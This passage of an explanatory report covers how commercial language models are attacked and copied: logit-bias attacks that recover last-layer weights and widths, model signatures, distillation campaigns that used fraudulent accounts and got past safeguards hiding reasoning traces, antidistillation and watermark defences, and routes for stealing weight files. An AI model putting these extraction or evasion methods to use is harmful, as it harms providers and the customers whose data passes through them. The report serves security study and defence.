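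| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the extracted weights matched the real ones to within 0.0007, again after alignment with an *h*-by-*h* matrix. The paper's text describes the full-layer attack as working on all five models, but its results list the extractions for the other three as not carried out, to protect the weights. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

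OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data afterwards. By then OpenAI had deprecated the three models whose widths the researchers did publish. They also found a small drop in the last singular value for ada and babbage, a sign that these models use layer normalisation, one of two common ways to rescale the hidden vector.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 full answers in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Designers usually choose powers of two, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that a few hundred corrupted answers had inflated the count. Their guess is plausible but unconfirmed. Carlini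 and colleagues know the width of an earlier version of the model from their own attack but have not released it.

### Telling models apart

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in identifying models than in copying them. They use the term "image" for the set of answers a model can give. In the four-word example, the logit of "sun" always equals the sum of those for "cat" and "dog". An answer with logits of 3, 1, 2 and 5 breaks this rule, so it must come from a different model. Real models have thousands of such rules, and even a little further training changes them. An answer from one saved version of Pythia-70m fitted that version's image, but not the images of the versions saved just before and after it.

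A customer could therefore check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. If the logits for a prompt change but the image doesn't, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only some of the earlier layers. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. But the company could avoid detection by training the model slightly further, so a mismatch between the two models' images would not clear it.

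The image is a poor signature if someone has a reason to fake it, because anyone who extracts it through the API can make up new answers that follow the same rules. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore proposed a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, a step the four-word example leaves out. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, and the last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so all of a model's answers lie on the surface of its own ellipsoid.

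They tested this on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's answers to fit the other models' images, as a forger would. The answers still lay closest to the ellipsoid of the model that had produced them, by several orders of magnitude. A single answer was enough to identify the model, provided it included the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

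Forging this signature requires the ellipsoid, which is far harder to extract than the image. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the model's width, and the computing time with its sixth power. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Extrapolating from small ellipsoids, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but they warn against relying on that figure and can't rule out a faster method.

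These costs also matter to a thief, because an attacker who had the ellipsoid would know a stolen last layer up to a rotation, leaving about half as many unknown numbers as without it. Carlini and colleagues tried this refinement on a 14-million-parameter model but considered it too slow for large commercial ones.

The 2025 paper suggests that the law could require providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check. But the check would require the answer's log-probabilities, which few customers receive or keep.

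### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, according to their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They notified the affected companies that December. Google restricted its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined a bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never let customers set a bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

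OpenAI's customers noticed the change when their programs stopped working. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities. The user had relied on the old behaviour to see the scores of particular tokens. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user found that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. The attack needs at least *h* logits per prompt, so 20 are far too few for a model whose width, *h*, is in the thousands.

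The restriction makes the attack more expensive but still possible, because the version that uses only the chosen token needs no log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack would cost ten times as much without the combination. Finlayson and colleagues, assuming a less efficient method, estimated that the cost of recovering the image of a GPT-3.5-sized model would rise from $512 to $16,384. They added that one person could pay this once and publish the result, letting anyone recover further full answers much more cheaply.

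Removing the logit bias would be a stronger defence, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would keep some of these uses and stop the attack. They also showed that a provider can disguise a model's width by adding columns of small weights to the last layer and feeding them random numbers. This change made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

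Adding noise to the logits protects a model's weights better than it protects its width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports a test on an artificial model 64 numbers wide. The test still recovered the right width when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. Noise also makes the probabilities less useful to paying customers.

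By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that Finlayson and colleagues knew of that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. Consistent with this, a developer reported in the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed. However, the developer was using an interface designed to imitate OpenAI's, and Google's own interface may behave differently.

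*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's top 20 scores (logits) could predict, better than chance, details of the input that the query had not asked about. As few as 100 examples were enough to train them. This leaks information about the input but does not give the attacker any of the model's parameters.

### Has anyone reached a deeper layer?

No published attack has recovered a second layer of a commercial language model in this way. The method relies on the last layer being purely linear, and the layers below it are not. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this, and wrote in their blog post that the attack could "probably not" be extended to the whole model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) covers the theft of whole models, but much simpler ones, such as the hidden Markov models used in early language software.

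Khilar argues that a cleverer method would not overcome the obstacle, because the outputs lack the necessary information. In his artificial model, the layer beneath the last one has 32 neurons, and the inputs to those neurons vary in only 8 of 64 possible directions. Of the 2,048 weights leading into the neurons, 1,792 affect only the unused directions, so nobody can learn them from the model's outputs. He could also add two neurons that cancel each other out, and no output would change.

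This argument should reassure providers less than it seems to, because a thief does not need the weights that never affect an answer, as with the small ReLU networks. Khilar's example shows that the exact weights of a deeper layer may be impossible to recover, but it does not rule out recovering an equivalent layer. He leaves open whether anyone can prove a similar limit for realistic models.

He did find that the outputs contain some information about the layer below. The usual method, counting singular values, gave this model a width of 40. Measuring how many directions the outputs can move in from any one point gave 7 or 8, and the true figure was 8. An attacker could use the gap between the two results to detect a narrow non-linear layer, but would not learn its weights.

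### What the last layer is worth

The last layer alone cannot run as a model, because it turns hidden vectors into logits but cannot turn text into hidden vectors. It also holds only about 2% of the parameters of LLaMA 7B and 0.4% of those of LLaMA 65B, based on the sizes Carlini and colleagues give.

The width is more useful, because it gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which many companies keep secret. Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. The total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters at a time. Knowing the width might save a competitor some guesswork, but they would still have to find the data and pay for the training.

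An attacker who has the layer can also calculate the hidden vector from a full set of logits, subject to the same unknown transformation. Carlini and colleagues thought this might strengthen other attacks or reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service changes a model, but tested neither idea. They saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, but considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial transformer.

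Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers did not need to change their APIs, because customers gain more from being able to check which model they are using than providers lose by revealing its width. Their argument is strongest for companies that train every layer themselves and keep all of them secret.

The final layer is far more useful to an attacker when the rest of the model is public. Carlini and colleagues cite 2021 research by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on models that combine a published network with a private final layer. The attacker can calculate such a model's hidden vectors directly, which removes the ambiguity, and needs only the final layer for a complete copy.

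## What does a copy trained on another model's answers gain?

A competitor who can't calculate a large model's parameters can still train their own model to behave like it. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student has its own architecture and weights, and can be far smaller than the teacher. The developer needs neither the teacher's source code nor its parameters, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

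The developer starts with prompts that cover the ability they want, such as 50,000 programming problems. They send these to the teacher, save the answers, and discard the bad ones, for instance by running each program to see whether it works. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the remaining answers more likely. The developer then tests the student on new problems. If its score rises from 30% to 60% and the teacher scores 80%, distillation has closed 60% of the gap.

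Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The usual loss, cross-entropy, multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the natural logarithm of the student's, adds the results and reverses the sign. Its gradient for each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, here −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction. If it adds 0.3 to the first and subtracts 0.2 and 0.1 from the others, the student's probabilities become 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17.

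Most commercial APIs return only the word the teacher outputs, so the developer treats that word's probability as 1. When the teacher outputs the first word, the gradient is −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which pushes the student too hard towards that word. But the teacher outputs it only 70% of the time, so over many answers the gradient again averages −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Withholding probabilities therefore forces the developer to collect more answers, but it doesn't prevent distillation.

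A student learns the teacher's behaviour only on the kinds of input its training prompts cover. Suppose a teacher triples any number up to 10 and answers 30 to anything larger. A student trained on its answers to the numbers from 1 to 10 may learn to triple everything, and would then answer 60 when asked about 20. It would match the teacher on every training prompt but on no number above 10.

Developers also use teachers to write new problems and to grade students' attempts. A student can learn from these grades through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both uses in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

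### What students gained in controlled tests

Early experiments suggested that student models mostly learn style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and problem-solving, the students came little or no closer to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the raters often missed their factual errors.

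Starting from a more capable base model helped more than adding imitation data. A student could also improve at one kind of factual question if it trained on ChatGPT's answers to many similar questions. The paper's negative result therefore applied to broad imitation by weak models, not to all distillation.

Liang and colleagues had more success with narrow tasks in *"Yes, My LoRD."* (2025), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics. In their method, Locality Reinforced Distillation, the student writes several attempts of its own instead of simply learning to repeat the teacher's answers, and training uses the teacher's answer to decide which attempts to reinforce. On tasks such as translation and summarisation, a model of 8 billion parameters trained this way came close to a commercial model said to have 175 billion. These results are weak evidence of how the two would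 compare on other tasks.

A student can learn even more from a reasoning model, which writes out its working, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before answering. The answer to a competition problem may be a three-digit number, but the trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the student learns to predict each one. The student's developer can also check the final number and discard traces that end in a wrong answer, which removes most of the faulty ones.

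*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two ways of training the same base model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. One version learned by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. The other learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared, mostly with its much larger R1 model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
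|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B model after distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation gave better results on all three tests and brought the student within 10 points of the teacher. DeepSeek distilled its own model, so it had full access to the traces and no reason to hide what it was doing. The company concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

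A student may need very few traces. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google Gemini model. It solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before this training and 15 after it. Making it reason for longer raised that to 17. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student must already have learned most of what it needed. The traces taught it to work through a problem at length, which the weaker students of 2023 could not have done as well.

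### Who has counted the campaigns, and how

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quotes a more cautious OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was reviewing "indications" that this may have happened. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called intellectual-property theft "possible" but offered no further evidence.

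The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The range of questions led Google to think the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the attack as it happened and protected Gemini's reasoning traces. It named no company and attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private firms around the world.

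Anthropic named three Chinese companies that month. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns. It counts exchanges, each of which consists of a request to Claude and the reply.

| Company | Anthropic's count, February 2026 | Anthropic's count, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
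| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, some of which paid with stolen cards or used credentials stolen from other customers. Some companies also got past safeguards that hide Claude's full reasoning. A seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other firms' services.

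Anthropic says it used internet addresses, technical details of the requests, signs in the companies' infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners to identify with high confidence the three companies it named in February. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

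This is detailed evidence that the companies used Claude, but outsiders can't check the counts because Anthropic published totals without the underlying logs. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the February report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Several of the companies also shared resellers. Some accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell how much of the traffic came from each company.

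The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help write software for developing its own models. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from their own models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way and kept at least some of the answers for training.

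Those customers may have lost more than Anthropic did. Their requests, which they thought were going only to a Chinese provider, included working passwords, internal company documents and surveillance records. Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, though it didn't answer those customers with Claude's replies. Anthropic found names and contact details from hundreds of Xiaomi's users in those conversations.

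On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, says the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the advisory does not allege that Beijing directed the campaigns.

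Five of the six companies the agencies accuse also appear in Anthropic's reports. This overlap gives the accusations some support, but Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the two lists may partly rest on the same evidence.

Some Chinese developers have openly described distilling American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which The Straits Times published in November 2026. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers establish that distillation from American models took place, but not that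 it reached the scale Anthropic and the agencies allege.

### The denials and the countercharge

China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also claimed that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

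The ministry is right about distillation. Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the deception, and a general defence of distillation doesn't address the allegations of false identities and stolen cards.

Another charge of hypocrisy is harder to dismiss, because American developers trained their own models on vast amounts of text without the writers' permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the companies making the accusations face copyright lawsuits over this. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. The companies argue that training on published work is fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. If so, it is difficult to explain why training on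 a chatbot's answers is theft. The developers have a stronger complaint about how their rivals obtained the answers, but the piracy case raised the same question about how Anthropic obtained the books.

### How much of a rival's ability comes from distillation?

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a measurement of its effect.

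Measuring the effect would require two versions of the same model, trained identically except that one never saw the American outputs. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model comes close to this design, though the teacher was DeepSeek's own model rather than an American one. The difference was about 26 points on competition maths. Nobody has published such a comparison for Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen or Zhipu's GLM. Anthropic says its own research found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

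DeepSeek trained its V3 base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If it had collected 10 billion tokens from American models, they would be less than 0.1% of that total, far too few to supply the base model's general knowledge of language and the world. The later stages of training use much less text, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could make a large difference there. The s1 result suggests the same, since 1,000 traces helped greatly, but only because the student model was already capable.

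When DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million, investors took this as a sign that leading models could be cheap. The agencies object that the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). DeepSeek had calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of processor time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and had stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The objection is a fair reply to people who treated $5.6 million as the whole cost of the model, but DeepSeek never claimed that it was.

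In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as equal to leading Western models, and critics immediately credited distillation, as the Jamestown Foundation recounts. Anthropic had by then attributed millions of exchanges to Moonshot. That attribution shows that Moonshot had the opportunity to distil, but not how much weaker K3 would have been without those exchanges.

The White House has conceded that copies made this way lack the original's full performance. Distillation can also leave a developer dependent on the model it copies. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. MiniMax's rush to the newest Claude model is consistent with that dependence.

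A student may gain much of its teacher's ability without its safeguards. If a developer collects only useful answers, the training data will contain no examples of refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep such protections. It also reports that a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills from exchanges that barely mention either subject, because better reasoning helps with both. Anthropic has published no details of that experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

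### Detecting the collectors

A single distillation request can look like ordinary work. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. The agencies advise them to watch for use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and accounts that act together.

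Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because resellers replace them. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's pools of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, and requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity.

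Honest customers will sometimes trigger these checks. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 99 distillers and 999 honest customers. The provider can reasonably ask everyone it flags for identification, but banning them all would mostly punish honest customers.

### Making the answers less useful

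Providers can also withhold the material that helps a student most. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace, and Google usually summarises Gemini's. A summary shows the customer roughly how the model reached its answer but omits most of the steps a student would imitate, which also makes mistakes harder for the customer to find. Providers can't hide the answer, so a student can still learn from finished programs, essays and translations.

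Another approach is to change the answers. Help Net Security reports that the agencies' suggestions for suspected distillers include limiting the depth of reasoning, making the style inconsistent and switching the account to a weaker model without notice. Google says some of its defences can make student models perform worse. The Next Web objects that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. The detector in the example above would wrongly flag ten honest customers for every distiller.

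In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a more exact way to spoil a trace. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. The provider calculates which change to the stand-in's parameters would most increase its errors on a test, then makes a second copy with a slight change in that direction. If the worsened copy gives a word a higher probability than the original stand-in does, training on that word tends to make a student worse, so the teacher chooses such words more often.

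Suppose the teacher gives two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each. Comparing the two stand-ins gives the first word a harm score of 0.2 and the second −0.2. The provider multiplies these scores by a strength setting, say 2, and adds the results to the words' logits. The probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. The teacher can still write a correct answer with either word, but over thousands of words these changes make the trace less useful for training a copy.

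In the researchers' tests on school and competition mathematics, students learned much less from these traces than from ordinary ones produced by a teacher of similar accuracy. A higher strength setting harms the student more but also lowers the teacher's accuracy, so paying customers get less accurate answers. The method also relies on the real student resembling the stand-in. A distiller could discard or rewrite odd traces, and the agencies say the Chinese companies already run checks to detect altered answers.

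### Proving that a model is a copy

A provider that wants to show that a rival's finished model was trained on its own model's answers needs evidence from behaviour that passes from teacher to student. The ellipsoid signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for identifying a model won't work here, because it depends on the last layer's weights and the student has different ones.

A watermark is one such behaviour. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model is slightly more likely to choose words from one half, called "green" words. Text written without the key should contain about 50% green words. If 130 of 200 words are green, that is 30 more than the expected 100, or about 4.2 standard deviations. A count at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts.

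Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that students can pick up a trace of this preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, they trained open models on watermarked answers and measured how strongly the models favoured green words. When they could inspect the student's weights, they detected the watermark even if only 5% of the student's training text carried it, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Detection works only if the provider added the watermark before the copying began, and a distiller can weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers. Liang and colleagues also report that their method of training on the student's own attempts reduces a watermark's effect.

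Dataset inference needs no such preparation. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the same tendency as membership inference, which is that a classifier is more confident on its training examples. A copy inherits some of this extra confidence, even if it was trained only on the original's answers. The owner compares the suspected copy's behaviour on the original's private training examples with its behaviour on similar examples that were not used to train the original. In tests on image classifiers, 50 training examples were enough to identify stolen models with more than 99% confidence. The method is harder to apply to language models, because a rival may have innocently trained on many of the same public web pages.

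These tests can show that a model learned from another, but not whether the developer broke any rules. The same watermark would appear in a student model whose developer had permission, or had collected the teacher's answers from public websites. A provider that wants to prove misconduct still needs account records.

### What the law forbids

Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. The clearest restrictions are contractual. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Without permission, Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems and Google's forbid distilling Gemini. A contract binds only those who accept it, so a provider may have no contract claim against a company that bought transcripts from someone else. A judgment against a company in China would also be difficult to enforce.

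Copyright gives providers little help. US courts require a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally has no copyright to infringe. OpenAI's terms also give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in an answer.

Trade-secret law is less certain. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) but forbids acquiring a secret by theft or misrepresentation. A distiller who paid honestly could argue that they had only studied a product on public sale. Fake identities weaken that defence, and using stolen cards or credentials is a crime whatever the purpose. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a company might have misappropriated a trade secret by using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote for free. Collecting millions of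 chatbot answers is closely comparable, but no court has settled whether the same reasoning applies.

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told federal agencies in the memo that actors based mostly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, the government promised in the memo to help American companies defend themselves and to take steps to hold the foreign companies accountable. A memo to agencies can't make distillation a crime. TechRadar reports that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

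The US government could impose sanctions without winning a lawsuit. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that covert distillation amounting to intellectual-property theft could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against such theft. A US official said they made no concrete commitments. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data.

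## How are the weight files themselves taken?

Someone who copies the weight files gets the original model without sending it any queries, whereas distillation produces only an approximation. To run the stolen model, they need only its architecture and enough computing power. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

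The thief also avoids nearly all the cost, because they pay only to run the model and not to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words.

The owner cannot recall or correct a stolen copy, or monitor or block what the thief does with it. The thief can train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on models with published weights "effectively meaningless", and the same reasoning applies to stolen weights.

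### Why the size of the file matters

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per parameter, this doubles to 4.4 hours. An intruder with one uninterrupted night could therefore copy the whole model over an ordinary office connection.

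The model's normal output is tiny by comparison. A token of English text is about four bytes, so a server that produces 10,000 tokens per second sends only 40 kilobytes per second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 290 days. If the owner caps outgoing traffic just above the normal level, a theft that would have taken hours takes months, which gives the security team far longer to notice it. RAND recommends enforcing the cap in hardware for models that need protection from state attackers, because those attackers may gain control of the software.

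Some experts RAND interviewed considered these caps extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The scale of the service explains part of this disagreement. A data centre that produces a million tokens per second sends out 4 megabytes per second, and a thief who used a tenth of that capacity would have the terabyte in about a month. The owner also sometimes has to move weights between sites, and a thief can try to exploit the exception that allows this. Network caps also don't prevent someone from copying the weights to a portable drive and carrying it out.

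### Leaks by insiders and partners

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. It found evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of them, though mostly to steal other things.

| Group | Number of routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the owner has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
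| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Measuring a chip's emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software the owner uses |
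| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights did not require a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone posted the files online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of an early customer.

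RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. In both cases the company had chosen to give the files to outsiders, and its own security could not protect their copies. The leaks are therefore good evidence of the risk of sharing weights, but weak evidence of how hard it is to steal weights a company keeps to itself.

### Has an intruder stolen a frontier model?

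No intruder has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models, whose developer keeps the weights secret). The closest precedents involve other secrets at similar companies. In Operation Aurora, which became public in 2010, attackers used targeted phishing messages to reach the trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies. In 2022, Microsoft confirmed that the group Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code.

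RAND also describes a breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager. The breach began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier. AI developers face the same risk, because an attacker who takes over one employee's machine may be able to use that person's access to the weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups go undetected for years. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered such a theft might also have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

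### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The most prominent criminal case over stolen AI technology concerned chips and data centres. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, had access to confidential designs for its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google in December 2023.

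According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a network component called SmartNIC, and software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the accounts of the case lists model weights among the files. The first indictment concerned more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

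While still at Google, Ding became involved with the Chinese technology company Rongshu and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and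 he found that the evidence did not show this for the period of the thefts. The trade-secret convictions, which do not require a link to a government, remained.

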